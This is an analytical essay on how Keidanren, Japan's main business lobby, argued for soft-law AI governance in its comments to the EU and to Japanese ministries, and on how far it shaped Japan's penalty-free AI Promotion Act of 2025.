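# Keidanren's case for soft law and its part in Japan's AI Promotion Act

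## What Keidanren is, and its objections to the EU's AI law

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the main lobby group for Japan's large companies. Since 2019 it has argued that government should promote and fund artificial intelligence (AI) and govern it mostly through guidelines. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, which takes much the same approach and carries no penalties. The question is how far Keidanren shaped the Act rather than merely agreeing with ministries that were already moving toward that approach.

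### The federation

Jiji Press described Keidanren as Japan's top business lobby in *Keidanren Chief Calls for Boosting Japan's Growth Potential* (2026). On 1 April 2026 Keidanren had 1,763 members: 1,580 companies, 150 industry and regional associations, and 33 special members. It was founded in August 1946 and took its present form in 2002, when it merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation for labour relations. Masakazu Tokura chaired it from 2021 until May 2025, when Yoshinobu Tsutsui of the insurer Nippon Life succeeded him. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act the same month, so the law was drafted during Tokura's term.

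Keidanren's proposals come from several dozen policy committees, each chaired by company executives and supported by a department of the secretariat. The Committee on Digital Economy handles AI. In June 2026, its chairs were executives of Hitachi, the telecoms group NTT and the retailer Seven & i (Keidanren, 2026). The committee's AI Utilization Strategy Task Force signed the comments that Keidanren sent to Brussels.

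Keidanren's committees also publish yearly work plans. Those in *2025年度 政策委員会等活動計画* (2025) are dated 29 May 2025, one day after the Diet passed the Act. The Digital Economy Committee's plan covers data sharing between companies, the review of the privacy law and cross-border data flows, but has no item on AI legislation. Keidanren may have thought the matter settled, or may have turned to laws that were still open.

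In its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), Keidanren credits its proposals with shaping national policy on the economy, public finance, industry and science, and notes that five of its chairs since 2002 have sat on major government councils. The council seats are a matter of record, but the claim about its influence on policy is a lobby's own estimate of its success, and the passage does not mention AI law.

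### Japan's guidelines before the Act

Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty. Hard law means statutory duties backed by orders or penalties. According to Ichikawa's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), Japan's ministries had settled on soft law for AI well before the Act. The communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research in 2017, and the Cabinet Office published "human-centric" principles in 2019. In January 2022, the economy ministry issued governance guidelines that, in Ichikawa's reading, confirmed that government would issue non-binding guidance and companies would govern themselves. The communications and economy ministries kept this approach after ChatGPT arrived. They merged and updated their texts as the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and revised them in March 2025.

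The 2017 draft came out two years before Keidanren's campaign began, so the federation did not have to persuade the ministries to favor voluntary guidelines. It may have helped keep them in favor of that approach.

Ichikawa attributes Japan's preference for soft law to a public that worries less than Western publics about future AI, and to a legal system in which precautionary rules are hard to enact. Ichikawa reports that 2.5 percent of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy dealt with governance, against 65 percent in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the White Paper was largely a consultation about regulation and the Japanese text was a strategy for spreading AI. Japan prefers soft law to binding rules that would cover every sector at once, but the government has amended binding safety rules in fields such as self-driving cars,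 where a malfunction can injure people.

Ichikawa acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors ignore them. Guidelines can still work in Japan because most businesses there comply with government norms by custom.

Agile governance is the government's term for setting goals and continually revising rules with business and other parties, instead of relying on fixed, detailed rules. The economy ministry, METI, developed it in a study group. *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 17 回 議事録* (2022), the minutes of the group's September 2022 meeting, lists members from NEC, NTT Communications, the AI firm PKSHA, the software firm LayerX and Airbnb Japan, along with professors and lawyers. It lists nobody representing Keidanren, although NEC and the NTT group both supply senior officers of the federation. One speaker contrasted the existing approach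 of deciding everything in advance so that nothing can go wrong with moving quickly and, when an accident happens, explaining it and putting it right.

Company people helped the group work out agile governance, which was meant to be stricter than soft law. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, proposed basing the new system on strict civil liability and collective responsibility, with compensation for victims and exemptions for those who met set conditions. Sanctions would give companies a reason to disclose what had gone wrong. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer in the group, argued that Japanese regulators rarely punish companies because companies overreact to the mere risk of punishment, and doubted that this could last as markets globalise. Another participant saw Keidanren as an obstacle to sanctions, complaining that it had used the constitutional ban on double punishment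 as a pretext for opposing discretionary fines in competition law.

The AI Promotion Act is a basic law, a type of Japanese statute that sets principles, provides for plans and government bodies, and puts few or no enforceable duties on private parties. For companies, it therefore works much like soft law. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, links the Act to both the earlier guidelines and agile governance.

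### Binding rules on the EU model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the usual contrast to soft law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, those that could do serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the draft that Keidanren read in 2021, the provider of such a system had to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Before going on sale, the system also had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. Other systems face mainly transparency duties or none, and the final law has separate rules for general-purpose models. Fines range from €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 1 to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to FPF. The EU has been applying the law in stages since early 2025.

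### 2020: guidelines first

Keidanren first commented on these plans in June 2020, when the Commission was consulting on its White Paper. Keidanren's *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) objected to binding rules as such, at least for the time being. The federation wrote that AI "is simply a tool" and that risk comes from uses and users. It therefore thought it premature to define and regulate high-risk AI, and said the Commission should write guidelines instead. That month JEITA, the association of Japan's electronics industry, also preferred regularly updated guidelines to new laws "at this point" (JEITA, 2020).

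In its next paper the Commission laid out options running from soft law to a statute covering every AI application. Keidanren's *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020), dated 10 September, went through them:

- **Soft law.** Keidanren called this effective wherever existing rules do not reach. It wanted government and industry to build a joint scheme for evaluating the voluntary steps that companies take.
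- **A statute for remote biometric identification only**, such as face recognition. Definitions were still unsettled, so practical guidelines should clarify them first.
- **A statute for high-risk AI.** The Commission's criteria were "indispensable" for the future but still very hard to validate technically. Keidanren proposed a road map, drawn up with experts, and measures under each sector's existing rules.
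- **A statute for all AI.** Keidanren rejected this as inappropriate, because software that optimises a production line or saves energy poses no risk to rights or safety.

The last argument is the strongest of the four, but it applied to an option the Commission did not choose. The law it later proposed puts its burdens on risky uses. Keidanren's case for soft law is weaker. The Commission had observed that users will trust AI more if they can enforce legal requirements in court than if they must rely on voluntary commitments. Keidanren responded to that passage by warning that suppliers could face unforeseen lawsuits when a model changes through learning, which is a different issue. Elsewhere it wrote that corporate self-governance was "particularly important for the protection of fundamental rights", but it did not explain what a person would do if a company governed itself badly.

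Keidanren still welcomed the discussion of a harmonised European framework, arguing that one clear set of rules would lower the cost of compliance and make AI products more credible. It said any new regulation should be the minimum required and should not overlap with existing law. For instance, medical equipment rules should govern the AI inside medical equipment.

### 2021: comments on the draft law

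The Commission published its draft in April 2021 and took comments until 6 August, receiving 304 by then, according to JD Supra. Keidanren's paper is dated 6 August. The English version, *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act*, opens by agreeing with the draft's aims, which it says are shared by what Keidanren called its "Trusted Quality AI Ecosystem", AI that people trust and that helps to solve environmental and social problems. Most of the rest is an article-by-article list of requests. The paper no longer calls regulation premature and does not ask for guidelines in place of the law.

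Keidanren's first complaint was that the definitions of banned and high-risk AI left too much room for interpretation, and it wanted clearer terms, examples and guidelines. Many of its questions were practical, such as whether a home camera that watches for fire or monitors a baby counts as a "safety component", or whether a shop that tracks the general flow of customers without identifying anyone is using remote biometric identification. It argued that the ban on subliminal techniques should cover only deliberate use, so that games and advertising would not fall under it by accident. Legislators could meet these objections by changing the wording, without giving up any binding duty. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by AI associations from several EU countries, also found that the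 draft lacked clear definitions.

Keidanren warned that the law's vague terms would create uncertainty, which would discourage investment in Europe, hold back new AI companies and possibly harm innovation and national security. It offered no figures or cases in support. On this argument, clearer terms would remove much of the harm.

Keidanren's demand that new restrictions stay at "the necessary minimum", which it had also made in 2020, is a different kind of objection. It concerns the amount of hard law, however well drafted. Several of Keidanren's requests about enforcement belong with it. Keidanren opposed regular conformity assessments for systems that change through updates and learning. It also said that authorities should not have access to source code, because companies should first have the chance to explain themselves and because, in its reading, the Japan-EU trade agreement already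 prohibited such demands. The two language versions differ slightly on fines. In English, Keidanren warned of excessive restriction "if" penalties were too broad and fines too large, while the Japanese original, *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021), treated the fines as already very high. In both, Keidanren asked for penalties that fit the offence, the gain and the intent, and so accepted that there would be some.

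Keidanren also objected that strict rules for providers, with few for anyone else, could obstruct the trusted AI that the Commission wanted, because providers cannot control what customers do with a system. It argued that a provider should not be liable if a user altered a product and used it for a banned purpose without the provider's involvement. This is a reasonable point about how to divide duties. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Brussels, also asked for clear responsibilities on each side, while supporting the aim of a single framework for all sectors.

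Some of Keidanren's proposed wording would have gone much further, though. The draft required providers to tell users about "known and foreseeable" circumstances that could create risks. Keidanren wanted to limit this to what the provider itself had foreseen because, it argued, foresight varies from company to company. This change would weaken the duty, although it reads as a clarification, because a provider that looked less carefully for risks would have to tell its users less.

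Finally, Keidanren asked the EU to consult industry from outside its borders while it settled the details, both in international standards bodies and in the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board, where it wanted industry representatives to be members. It also asked the EU to keep reviewing the rules with industry after they took effect. These requests concern procedure and are compatible with binding law, but they are also close to what Japan's government means by agile governance.

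The federation already had such seats in Tokyo. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025), the membership list of its council on AI and society, includes Nobuhiro Endo of NEC as a Keidanren vice chair. Shinichi Urakawa, head of the Digital Economy Committee's planning group, sat on a panel about digital infrastructure at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the agency's *国内外デジタル化動向を踏まえたデジタルエコシステムのあり方に関する検討会 構成員名簿* (2025). Neither body drafted the AI Promotion Act, so the two seats are evidence only of access to officials.

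## What Keidanren asked of Japan's government, 2019 to 2024

In Tokyo, Keidanren wrote its own plans rather than commenting on other people's, as it did in Brussels. It asked mostly for public support with computing power, research funding, data and training. It said less about rules, and what it did say was less definite.

### From 2019 to the arrival of ChatGPT

Keidanren wrote its *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) mainly for companies. The strategy set out five principles, such as developing "trusted quality AI", and five levels through which a company becomes "AI-ready". Keidanren asked the government for open public data, changes to the education system, and international research centres that would bring together industry, universities and the state.

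Keidanren told companies to write their own internal rules and to "explore legal frameworks with government and users". It emphasized agreements between the parties where AI affected someone's rights or where it was unclear who was liable, and it wanted better insurance for accidents. Such contracts suit a manufacturer and its software supplier but do little for a person outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom a program has rejected.

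The Cabinet Secretariat's website holds Keidanren's Japanese slides on the strategy, numbered like a meeting handout, so officials evidently received it.

Keidanren returned to the subject in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, with *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023), a short paper by its AI task force. (Society 5.0 is the government's name for a society that uses digital technology to solve social problems.) The task force wanted a "command center" inside government, a comprehensive national strategy and "guardrails" for generative AI. It mentioned soft law once, as an option for copyright. Keidanren was joining a discussion that politicians and officials had already started. The task force cited an AI white paper that a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had given the prime minister, and a summary of the issues published by the government's new AI Strategy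 Council.

### Strategy II: what the state should provide

Keidanren made its fullest statement on 17 October 2023 in *AI Utilization Strategy II*. It argued that Japan had to move from being ready for AI to using it in every field, because stopping AI's development or use was "not a realistic option".

Keidanren's main request was for a single command centre to set one strategy from the top, covering AI, data, online trust and the rights of creators. It criticised "superficial" strategies that merely collect what each ministry is already doing. It did not ask for a statute to set up either the strategy or the command centre.

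It also asked for help with the things that AI developers and users need:

| Subject | Request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Help in acquiring GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and a study of making key goods in Japan | Countries and companies are scrambling for supply |
| Computing and research | Public funding for supercomputers and research, with a balance between generative AI, basic research and related technology | Japan lags in foundation models, the large models on which others build, and has limited resources |
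| Cloud services | A study of how best to use domestic clouds as well as foreign ones | Long-term research capacity |
| Data | A large Japanese-language database, with material from public institutes and companies | Most generative models learn from English data |
| People | Retraining, easier moves into growing industries, and basic AI teaching at each stage of school | Industrial change and a falling working population |

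Keidanren did not attach a sum of money to any of these requests. Some of them would have brought business to members such as NTT and NEC, which sell computing services, so Keidanren was speaking for possible suppliers as well as users.

### Strategy II: how to govern AI

Keidanren began its chapter on governance by accepting that AI uses affecting human life, human rights or society at a basic level had to be "appropriately regulated". It said government should not excessively restrict other uses. This approach resembles the EU's division by risk and goes further than Keidanren's position in 2020, when it told the Commission that defining high-risk AI was premature.

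Keidanren's Japanese outline of the strategy uses a looser word, *kiritsu* (規律), which means something like discipline or order and can cover guidelines and self-imposed rules as well as statutes. A Japanese reader therefore need not take the sentence as a call for law, as an English reader probably would. Keidanren did not say in either language which uses it had in mind or who should decide.

Keidanren asked the government to set out the separate responsibilities of developers, of service providers that build on someone else's model, and of users, so that developers and providers would not have to do everything. It did not say how to divide those responsibilities. Keidanren had raised the same problem in Brussels.

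In Strategy II, Keidanren recommended respect for voluntary efforts and openness to "norms, market principles, and soft law", rather than legal regulation alone. It did not discuss whether AI law should have penalties. It asked for "a flexible system of governance", which is close in meaning to "agile governance", though it did not use that phrase. The strategy does not show that Keidanren adopted the economy ministry's full theory.

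Keidanren also warned against excessive demands on developers and service providers. It expected the government's coming guidelines on guardrails to be "highly foreseeable and specific". This is in some tension with its request for flexibility, because specific guidelines go out of date sooner than general ones, and companies must then rebuild the procedures they based on them. Frequent revision keeps the rules current but makes them somewhat less predictable, and Keidanren did not discuss how much of one it would give up for the other.

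Keidanren's request for consistency with other countries was sensible for companies that sell abroad, but it did not by itself favour soft law, because matching the EU's draft statute, by then two and a half years old, would have meant binding duties. Keidanren responded to this problem by warning that some countries' rules might restrict AI too much or lack transparency. It preferred coordination through the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on advanced AI under Japan's chairmanship.

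Keidanren also wanted the government to intervene in some areas. If one company or a few came to dominate AI development or the platforms through which people use AI, it wanted them "prevented from abusing their superior bargaining position". Keidanren thought Japan was far behind in foundation models, so such a rule would probably affect mostly foreign companies. It also wanted Japan to have a say in how openly foreign AI and platform companies publish their specifications and run their services. But it wanted the government to resist foreign governments that demand Japanese companies' data, algorithms or models. Both positions protect Japanese industry, and they are compatible because publishing specifications reveals much less than handing over a model.

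### Copyright

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission, to the extent that they need the works for data analysis. Keidanren's task force explained that developers still need permission if the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work and the circumstances. It is hard to tell when this exception applies.

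In Strategy II, Keidanren asked the government to clarify how the article applies to generative AI and to supply more examples and precedents. It did not ask the government to repeal the article or widen the exemption. It said that if Japan let owners opt their works out of training, the rules should not place excessive limits or burdens on the businesses using the works. It also asked for guidance on when an AI's output is similar enough to an existing work, and dependent enough on it, to infringe copyright.

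Keidanren also wanted Japan to examine a system that would, as far as technically possible, return appropriate profits to rights holders based on how developers had actually used their works as training data. It wanted Japan to build AI from which developers could delete specific data after training. Its reasons were largely commercial. Japanese images and video sell abroad regardless of language, and Keidanren feared that others would use them freely while Japan lost the income. It noted that rights in Japanese content are split among many holders, who find it hard to act together.

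The strategy left open who would pay. Keidanren did not want users to bear the risk of infringement, service providers to bear it alone, or companies that train models to face heavy opt-out rules. Yet paying content owners according to actual use would burden developers considerably, because they would have to record what went into a model. Keidanren's members include both owners and users of content, and the strategy reads like a compromise between them.

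### Comments on the AI Guidelines for Business

The government took comments on its draft AI guidelines for companies from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and Keidanren was one of 47 organisations that responded. The communications and economy ministries published their replies in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*. They grouped similar comments, so only some of the requests can be attributed to Keidanren with certainty.

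On its own, Keidanren asked the ministries to list the types of risk that companies should manage and ways to estimate their impact, in keeping with its earlier call for specific guidelines. The ministries noted the request and pointed to the risks in the annex. Keidanren also asked them to make clear that a list of information about datasets gave only examples, and they agreed.

Several shared requests were about softening duties:

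- With JEITA, Keidanren objected to a line under which companies "should" meet both local law and stakeholders' expectations. The ministries kept "should" for the law and made the response to stakeholders something they merely expect.
- With Google and JEITA, it asked for gentler wording on what businesses using AI must tell the people concerned. The ministries changed the text to providing information "within a reasonable range".
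- With JEITA, Microsoft's Japanese arm and the software company SAS, it wanted to avoid any suggestion that a human must always take part in a decision. The ministries kept their text, because they thought companies should at least consider whether a human is necessary.

Another entry, under the names of Google and Keidanren, includes a request to add words such as "intentionally" to narrow a passage against AI that manipulates people. The ministries said they would revise the text. They did not record whether Google or Keidanren made the request, but Keidanren had asked the EU for a similar limit in 2021.

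These are direct but small signs of Keidanren's influence, since the guidelines were voluntary before it commented and remained so afterwards. The ministries also named eleven organisations whose comments supported the soft-law approach, including Google, SoftBank and an association of consumer advisers, but not Keidanren.

### The 2024 economic proposals

On 16 April 2024, Keidanren included its AI requests in a wider plan for industry, *日本産業の再飛躍へ* (2024). It asked the government to write an "Industrial Strategy 2040" with business and universities, and to concentrate investment in the next three years or so to make Japan a great power in AI and robots. It wanted the state to commit to several years of spending where private companies could not act alone. Keidanren again asked for domestic clouds and shared data. It also asked for cheap and stable electricity, including much more nuclear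 power, because it expected generative AI to increase demand.

Keidanren called for a thorough review of laws and regulations that might obstruct new technology. It also wanted Japan to develop an ethics for the age of AI and robots and to lead in making international rules. Copyright had become a matter for national debate. In 2023 Keidanren had asked for competition law to check dominant firms, but it now wanted a longer-term review of that law to make Japan more competitive.

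Keidanren's FUTURE DESIGN 2040, published on 9 December 2024, was broader still. According to The Japan Times (2024), Keidanren was responding to the falling birth rate, the ageing population and the lack of energy resources, and it proposed higher taxes on the rich. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) listed six policy areas in the plan, ranging from social security to economic diplomacy and including "new value through innovation" but not AI. JAIF thought Keidanren meant the plan to influence the government's energy and climate policies, due that month.

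The figures in these proposals are targets and projections for the whole economy, not requests for an AI budget. In April 2024, Keidanren referred to a goal of 115 trillion yen in private capital investment in fiscal 2027. At a meeting in January 2025, it set new targets of 135 trillion yen for fiscal 2030 and 200 trillion for fiscal 2040, with AI and decarbonisation as areas for joint public and private investment, according to The Japan Times (2025). Keidanren's slides from that meeting include the FUTURE DESIGN 2040 projections that nominal GDP would reach 737 trillion yen in fiscal 2030 and 1,006 trillion in fiscal 2040 if Japan carried out the reforms. In the slides, the government's role is to invest strategically under long-term plans and reform regulation.

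### Keidanren's reasons

The best argument for flexible rules is that AI changes quickly. In 2019, Keidanren's examples of AI were AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and systems that identify and measure things. In 2023, it was writing about chatbots and image generators. A detailed law written in 2019 would have missed much of what people wanted to regulate four years later.

The economy ministry (METI) had given similar reasons for making its January 2022 guidelines non-binding. A commenter had asked what anyone would gain by following non-binding guidelines or lose by ignoring them, and feared that nobody would consult them. METI replied in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) that AI was still developing and its risks varied with use and design, so binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate for the time being.

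The commenter's question is still a good one, because rapid change is a reason to keep technical detail out of a statute but does not determine whether there should be penalties. A parliament can write a lasting duty into law, leave the detail to guidelines that officials revise every year, and still punish a company that conceals an accident or ignores an order. Inatani's proposal to the economy ministry's study group similarly combined flexible rules with strict liability. Keidanren itself wrote in 2023 that its 2019 principles were "still universally applicable", so at least some rules can outlast a change of technology.

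Japan's lag in AI is a strong reason for public spending. If a country has no models of its own, foreign suppliers decide what it pays, how the models are designed and how well they work in its language. Keidanren also doubted that such a country could lead in writing international rules. In April 2024 Keidanren spoke of a "digital defeat", in which the more Japan digitises, the more it pays abroad. The lag is also some reason to place only light duties on developers who are trying to catch up. It is less relevant to the duties of a bank or an employer that uses AI to make decisions about people.

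Soft law may put Japanese companies at a disadvantage. In the 2024 consultation, the ministries recorded a complaint that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as compulsory in practice, while foreign companies tend to see no duty to follow them. The commenter wanted weaker wording, but binding rules for both would also reduce this difference.

Keidanren also called the labour shortage, which a shrinking population is making worse, the gravest problem Japan faces. If employers cannot find people, slow adoption of AI leaves work undone. This is a good reason to spread AI quickly, but it does not show that penalties would slow its spread. Keidanren had written in 2019 that quality and reliability were "vital to the social and industrial penetration of AI", and enforceable rules might help to assure both. But if Masujima was right that Japanese companies overreact to the mere risk of punishment,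 penalties could deter useful and lawful projects. That would be a direct argument for leaving penalties out, but Keidanren did not make it in Strategy II.

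## How the AI Promotion Act was written, and Keidanren's part in it

Keidanren had a seat on the AI Policy Study Group, the panel whose report became the basis of the AI Promotion Act. The government set up the group in July 2024 under its AI Strategy Council, and it met seven times between 2 August 2024 and 4 February 2025. Its minutes name the outside witnesses but not the members who spoke, so readers have to infer much of what Keidanren's representative said.

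### The panel and its witnesses

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the fourteen-member study group. The official membership list identifies Miho Naganuma as both head of the international strategy group in Keidanren's Digital Economy Committee and a senior specialist at NEC. Four other members came from business: a Fujitsu researcher, NTT's chief cybersecurity strategist, and officers of the software and deep-learning associations. The rest were five academics, including Matsuo, two commercial lawyers, the head of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Yuka Kakinuma of an association of consumer advisers. Nobody on the study group represented authors, publishers or performers.

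The group heard fifteen witnesses in August and September 2024, nine of them companies. Keidanren was not a witness. According to the minutes of the 10 September hearing, the AI firm ABEJA said the best combination was soft law plus existing sector laws. Preferred Networks, another AI developer, argued that unethical AI disappears by itself because customers avoid it, and that the state should legislate only where the market fails to do this. When a member asked what existing law could not deal with, the company's representative knew of no concrete example.

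Two days later, Google asked the government to improve existing laws and legislate only for the gaps. NTT wanted soft law first, with hard law added in response to actual cases of harm. Microsoft's Japanese arm proposed harder law than Keidanren had asked for. It wanted developers of very high-risk models to have to notify the government, and the computing infrastructure behind such models to need a licence.

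### Keidanren's survey of its members

Naganuma submitted Keidanren's views to the group in writing on 26 December 2024. Her slides summarise a short survey of interested Keidanren members, run from 30 August to 11 September. AI developers gave 27 percent of the answers, and providers and users gave 35 percent each. Those percentages could have come from as few as 48 answers, and some companies answered in more than one role. Keidanren's secretariat, which compiled the replies, warned that they were not necessarily the federation's formally adopted position.

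The companies wanted existing law and soft law to remain central. They thought hard law should cover only the risks that current statutes miss, and that the government should specify the high-risk fields or functions it would apply to. They preferred rules under which the government sets overall goals and leaves the details to each industry. They also asked for certification schemes, a channel for companies' opinions, public procurement that would sustain AI research in Japan, and a clear division of responsibility between developers and providers.

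This was more specific than Strategy II. Keidanren now held that a statute is justified where existing law has a gap, and that high-risk fields should be identified industry by industry before any debate over whether they need hard law.

The slides came too late to shape the draft report. The study group already had the draft when it met at 8:30 that morning, and by 10:30 a joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council had approved it. But the survey had closed in September, and the group did not meet again until December. Keidanren could have given officials the results in between, but the minutes do not show whether it did.

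The minutes of the joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), include a statement that follows Naganuma's slides point by point. The speaker, almost certainly Naganuma, said that the draft report properly reflected this way of thinking, praised its consideration for business, and asked the government to listen to businesses when it drafted the law. Keidanren evidently liked the report, but its praise does not show that it influenced the draft.

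Other members wanted more protection for individuals. One, probably Kakinuma, called for strict legal regulation of AI fraud against consumers. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, submitted a memorandum on AI in hiring and education. He cited research that found no scientific basis for software that claims to read emotions from faces, and asked whether Japan should restrict the software's use. In its final report, the group asked the government to find out how employers use AI to screen applicants and to consider countermeasures, but it did not propose a restriction.

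According to the study group's minutes, one member at the earlier meeting that morning argued that the law should begin without penalties, because they would get everyone caught up in the fine detail of each duty. The member thought the government could consider a next stage once it had some experience. Another remark, made from industry's point of view, was that companies were watching incident reporting more closely than anything else. Any of the five business members could have made that remark.

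### The Interim Report's rule

The two bodies' Interim Report of 4 February 2025 recommended that the government respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with a problem.

They reasoned that penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back a new industry. Legislators also need time to define exactly what they are punishing, and the resulting law is hard to change. Guidelines are quick to revise but depend on companies' cooperation. The panel added that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new rule may make them hesitate more than necessary. Masujima had made much the same point in 2022.

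JEITA objected to the panel's reasoning, pointing out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies are a poor basis for the rules. The panel wanted the law to cover foreign suppliers, but it did not explain why they would respond to a duty that carries no penalty the way Japanese companies do.

The rule also leaves open how much harm has to occur before the government concludes that voluntary effort has failed. To help the government judge this, the panel recommended a statute that would let the state ask companies for information and investigate serious incidents. The statute's other main purpose was to strengthen the central body for AI policy. Ministries would continue to regulate medical devices, self-driving cars and infrastructure under existing laws.

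The panel's test favours soft law slightly more than Keidanren's survey did. Keidanren's members would have considered hard law wherever existing statutes left a serious risk uncovered. Under the panel's rule, the government would also have to doubt that companies could handle the risk themselves, which is closer to what Preferred Networks had said about the market.

### The demand for stricter rules

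The government received 4,557 comments on the draft between 27 December and 23 January, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The secretariat's list of organisations includes NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, JEITA, SoftBank, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not Keidanren. NEC, Naganuma's employer, obtained a few corrections, such as the proper name of the Hiroshima guidelines.

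Most of the companies worried about the burden of investigations, certification and disclosure. Many individuals wanted a law with penalties, particularly against deepfakes and training AI on creative work without permission. The newspaper publishers' association asked for a duty to disclose training data, and the record industry asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated content. The consumer advisers' association wanted the same rules to apply to Japanese and foreign suppliers.

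The secretariat responded to the calls for penalties by adding examples of what voluntary guidelines might contain and of crimes that existing law already covers. It told the panel on 4 February that the revisions did not change the report's substance, according to *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

Officials started on the bill before all the public comments were in. A Cabinet Office outline from December 2024 already contained the principles, the basic plan and the headquarters. By 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, officials were revising the wording article by article. One change was to ask citizens to take an interest in AI technology itself rather than in the promotion of AI research.

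The government had survey evidence as well as the public comments, which did not come from a cross-section of the public. In its summary of the bill, it cited a 2023 KPMG survey in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 percent thought existing rules made it safe to use. The government gave these figures as a reason for a new law, but the bill it proposed had no penalties.

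The 13 percent was the lowest among the 17 countries surveyed. The Interim Report places the 77 percent in the middle of the full list, though the summary compares it only with lower figures from the United States, Germany and China. The question also did not cover what kind of regulation people wanted. The survey is good evidence that the Japanese public distrusted the existing rules, and weaker evidence that it wanted fines.

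### What the Act contains

The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. The Act is short, with 28 articles and some supplementary provisions. Most of it tells the government what to do:

- **Headquarters (Articles 19 to 28).** The prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies, and can ask others for help when it has a special need.
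- **Basic plan (Article 18).** The headquarters drafts a national AI plan for the cabinet to adopt.
- **Support and guidelines (Articles 11 to 15).** The state promotes research, shared computing and data, training and education. It also issues guidelines in line with international norms.
- **Business (Article 7).** Companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business must cooperate with national and local measures. They should also try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries.
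- **Investigation (Article 16).** The state gathers information, analyses cases in which improper AI use has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice.
- **Review (supplementary Article 2).** The government reviews how the Act is working in light of events at home and abroad, and changes it if necessary. The clause sets no date.

Article 7, under which companies "must" cooperate, is the closest the Act comes to hard law for them. Research bodies and citizens need only "endeavour" to cooperate. But the Act does not list what companies must do, and it has no fine or enforceable order for a company that refuses.

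The day before the Act passed, the Upper House's cabinet committee attached a resolution of twenty points. In companies' favor, the committee asked that investigators protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens. It also responded to supporters of stricter rules by asking the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance, and regulation graded by risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new dangers. The resolution could not add duties to the Act, but the committee used it to put the case for harder law on record before the Act took effect.

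Some people saw the lack of penalties as an advantage. At the AI Strategy Council on 2 June, one member argued that authorities that can impose penalties often become cautious in unclear cases. Without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early and investigate them without fear, according to the member's remarks in *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). This is plausible for a company that wants to cooperate, but SoftBank had warned in its comments about foreign suppliers that weigh the risk of punishment against the profit and choose the profit.

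These minutes contain no statement by Keidanren welcoming the finished Act. The closest is a remark on 4 February by an unnamed member, probably Naganuma, who supported the Interim Report on behalf of the business community. The cabinet had not yet submitted the bill, so the remark endorsed only the report.

### Keidanren's requests and the result

The table compares the main requests in Strategy II and the 2024 survey with the Act. The last column names others who made similar requests at the hearings or in the public comments.

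| Keidanren's request | Result in the Act | Others with similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| A central body with one national strategy | Yes: the headquarters and basic plan | Hitachi, the legal website Bengo4.com |
| Public support for computing, data and research | Yes in principle, with no sums of money | Preferred Networks, Google (on data) |
| Training and AI education | Yes in principle | JEITA, the patent attorneys' association |
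| Existing law and soft law first | Yes: guidelines, and no penalties | ABEJA, Preferred Networks, Google, NTT, Fujitsu |
| Consistency with international rules | Yes, as a principle for guidelines | Google, Microsoft, JEITA |
| Separate responsibilities for developers, providers and users | No: Article 7 treats companies alike | JEITA, Google, LINE Yahoo |
| Clearly defined high-risk fields for hard law | No | JEITA, in part |
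| Certification schemes | No: the panel left them for later study | SoftBank |
| A channel for companies' views | No: only ministers sit in the headquarters | JEITA |
| A study of payments to owners of training data | No: the Act only mentions copyright infringement as a risk | None identical, though creative industries wanted more protection |

Keidanren got the broad structure it wanted, but many others had wanted the same structure. The government went further than Keidanren had requested by setting up the central body in a statute. The Act omits most of the requests that would have required the government to settle disputes between companies, such as who is responsible for a faulty system or who pays for training data. Keidanren had raised the issue of responsibility repeatedly since 2021, and would probably have obtained more on it if it had dictated the law.

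If a lobby persuades officials never to propose a fine, the comparison may not show it, because the text of the law would be the same if the officials had never wanted one.

### Other explanations

The ministries' existing practice explains much of the result. They had governed AI through guidelines since before Keidanren's campaign, and the panel built on those guidelines. The Act also works in a similar way to two earlier basic laws, one on science and technology and one on the digital society. Article 3 refers to the basic principles and policies in both.

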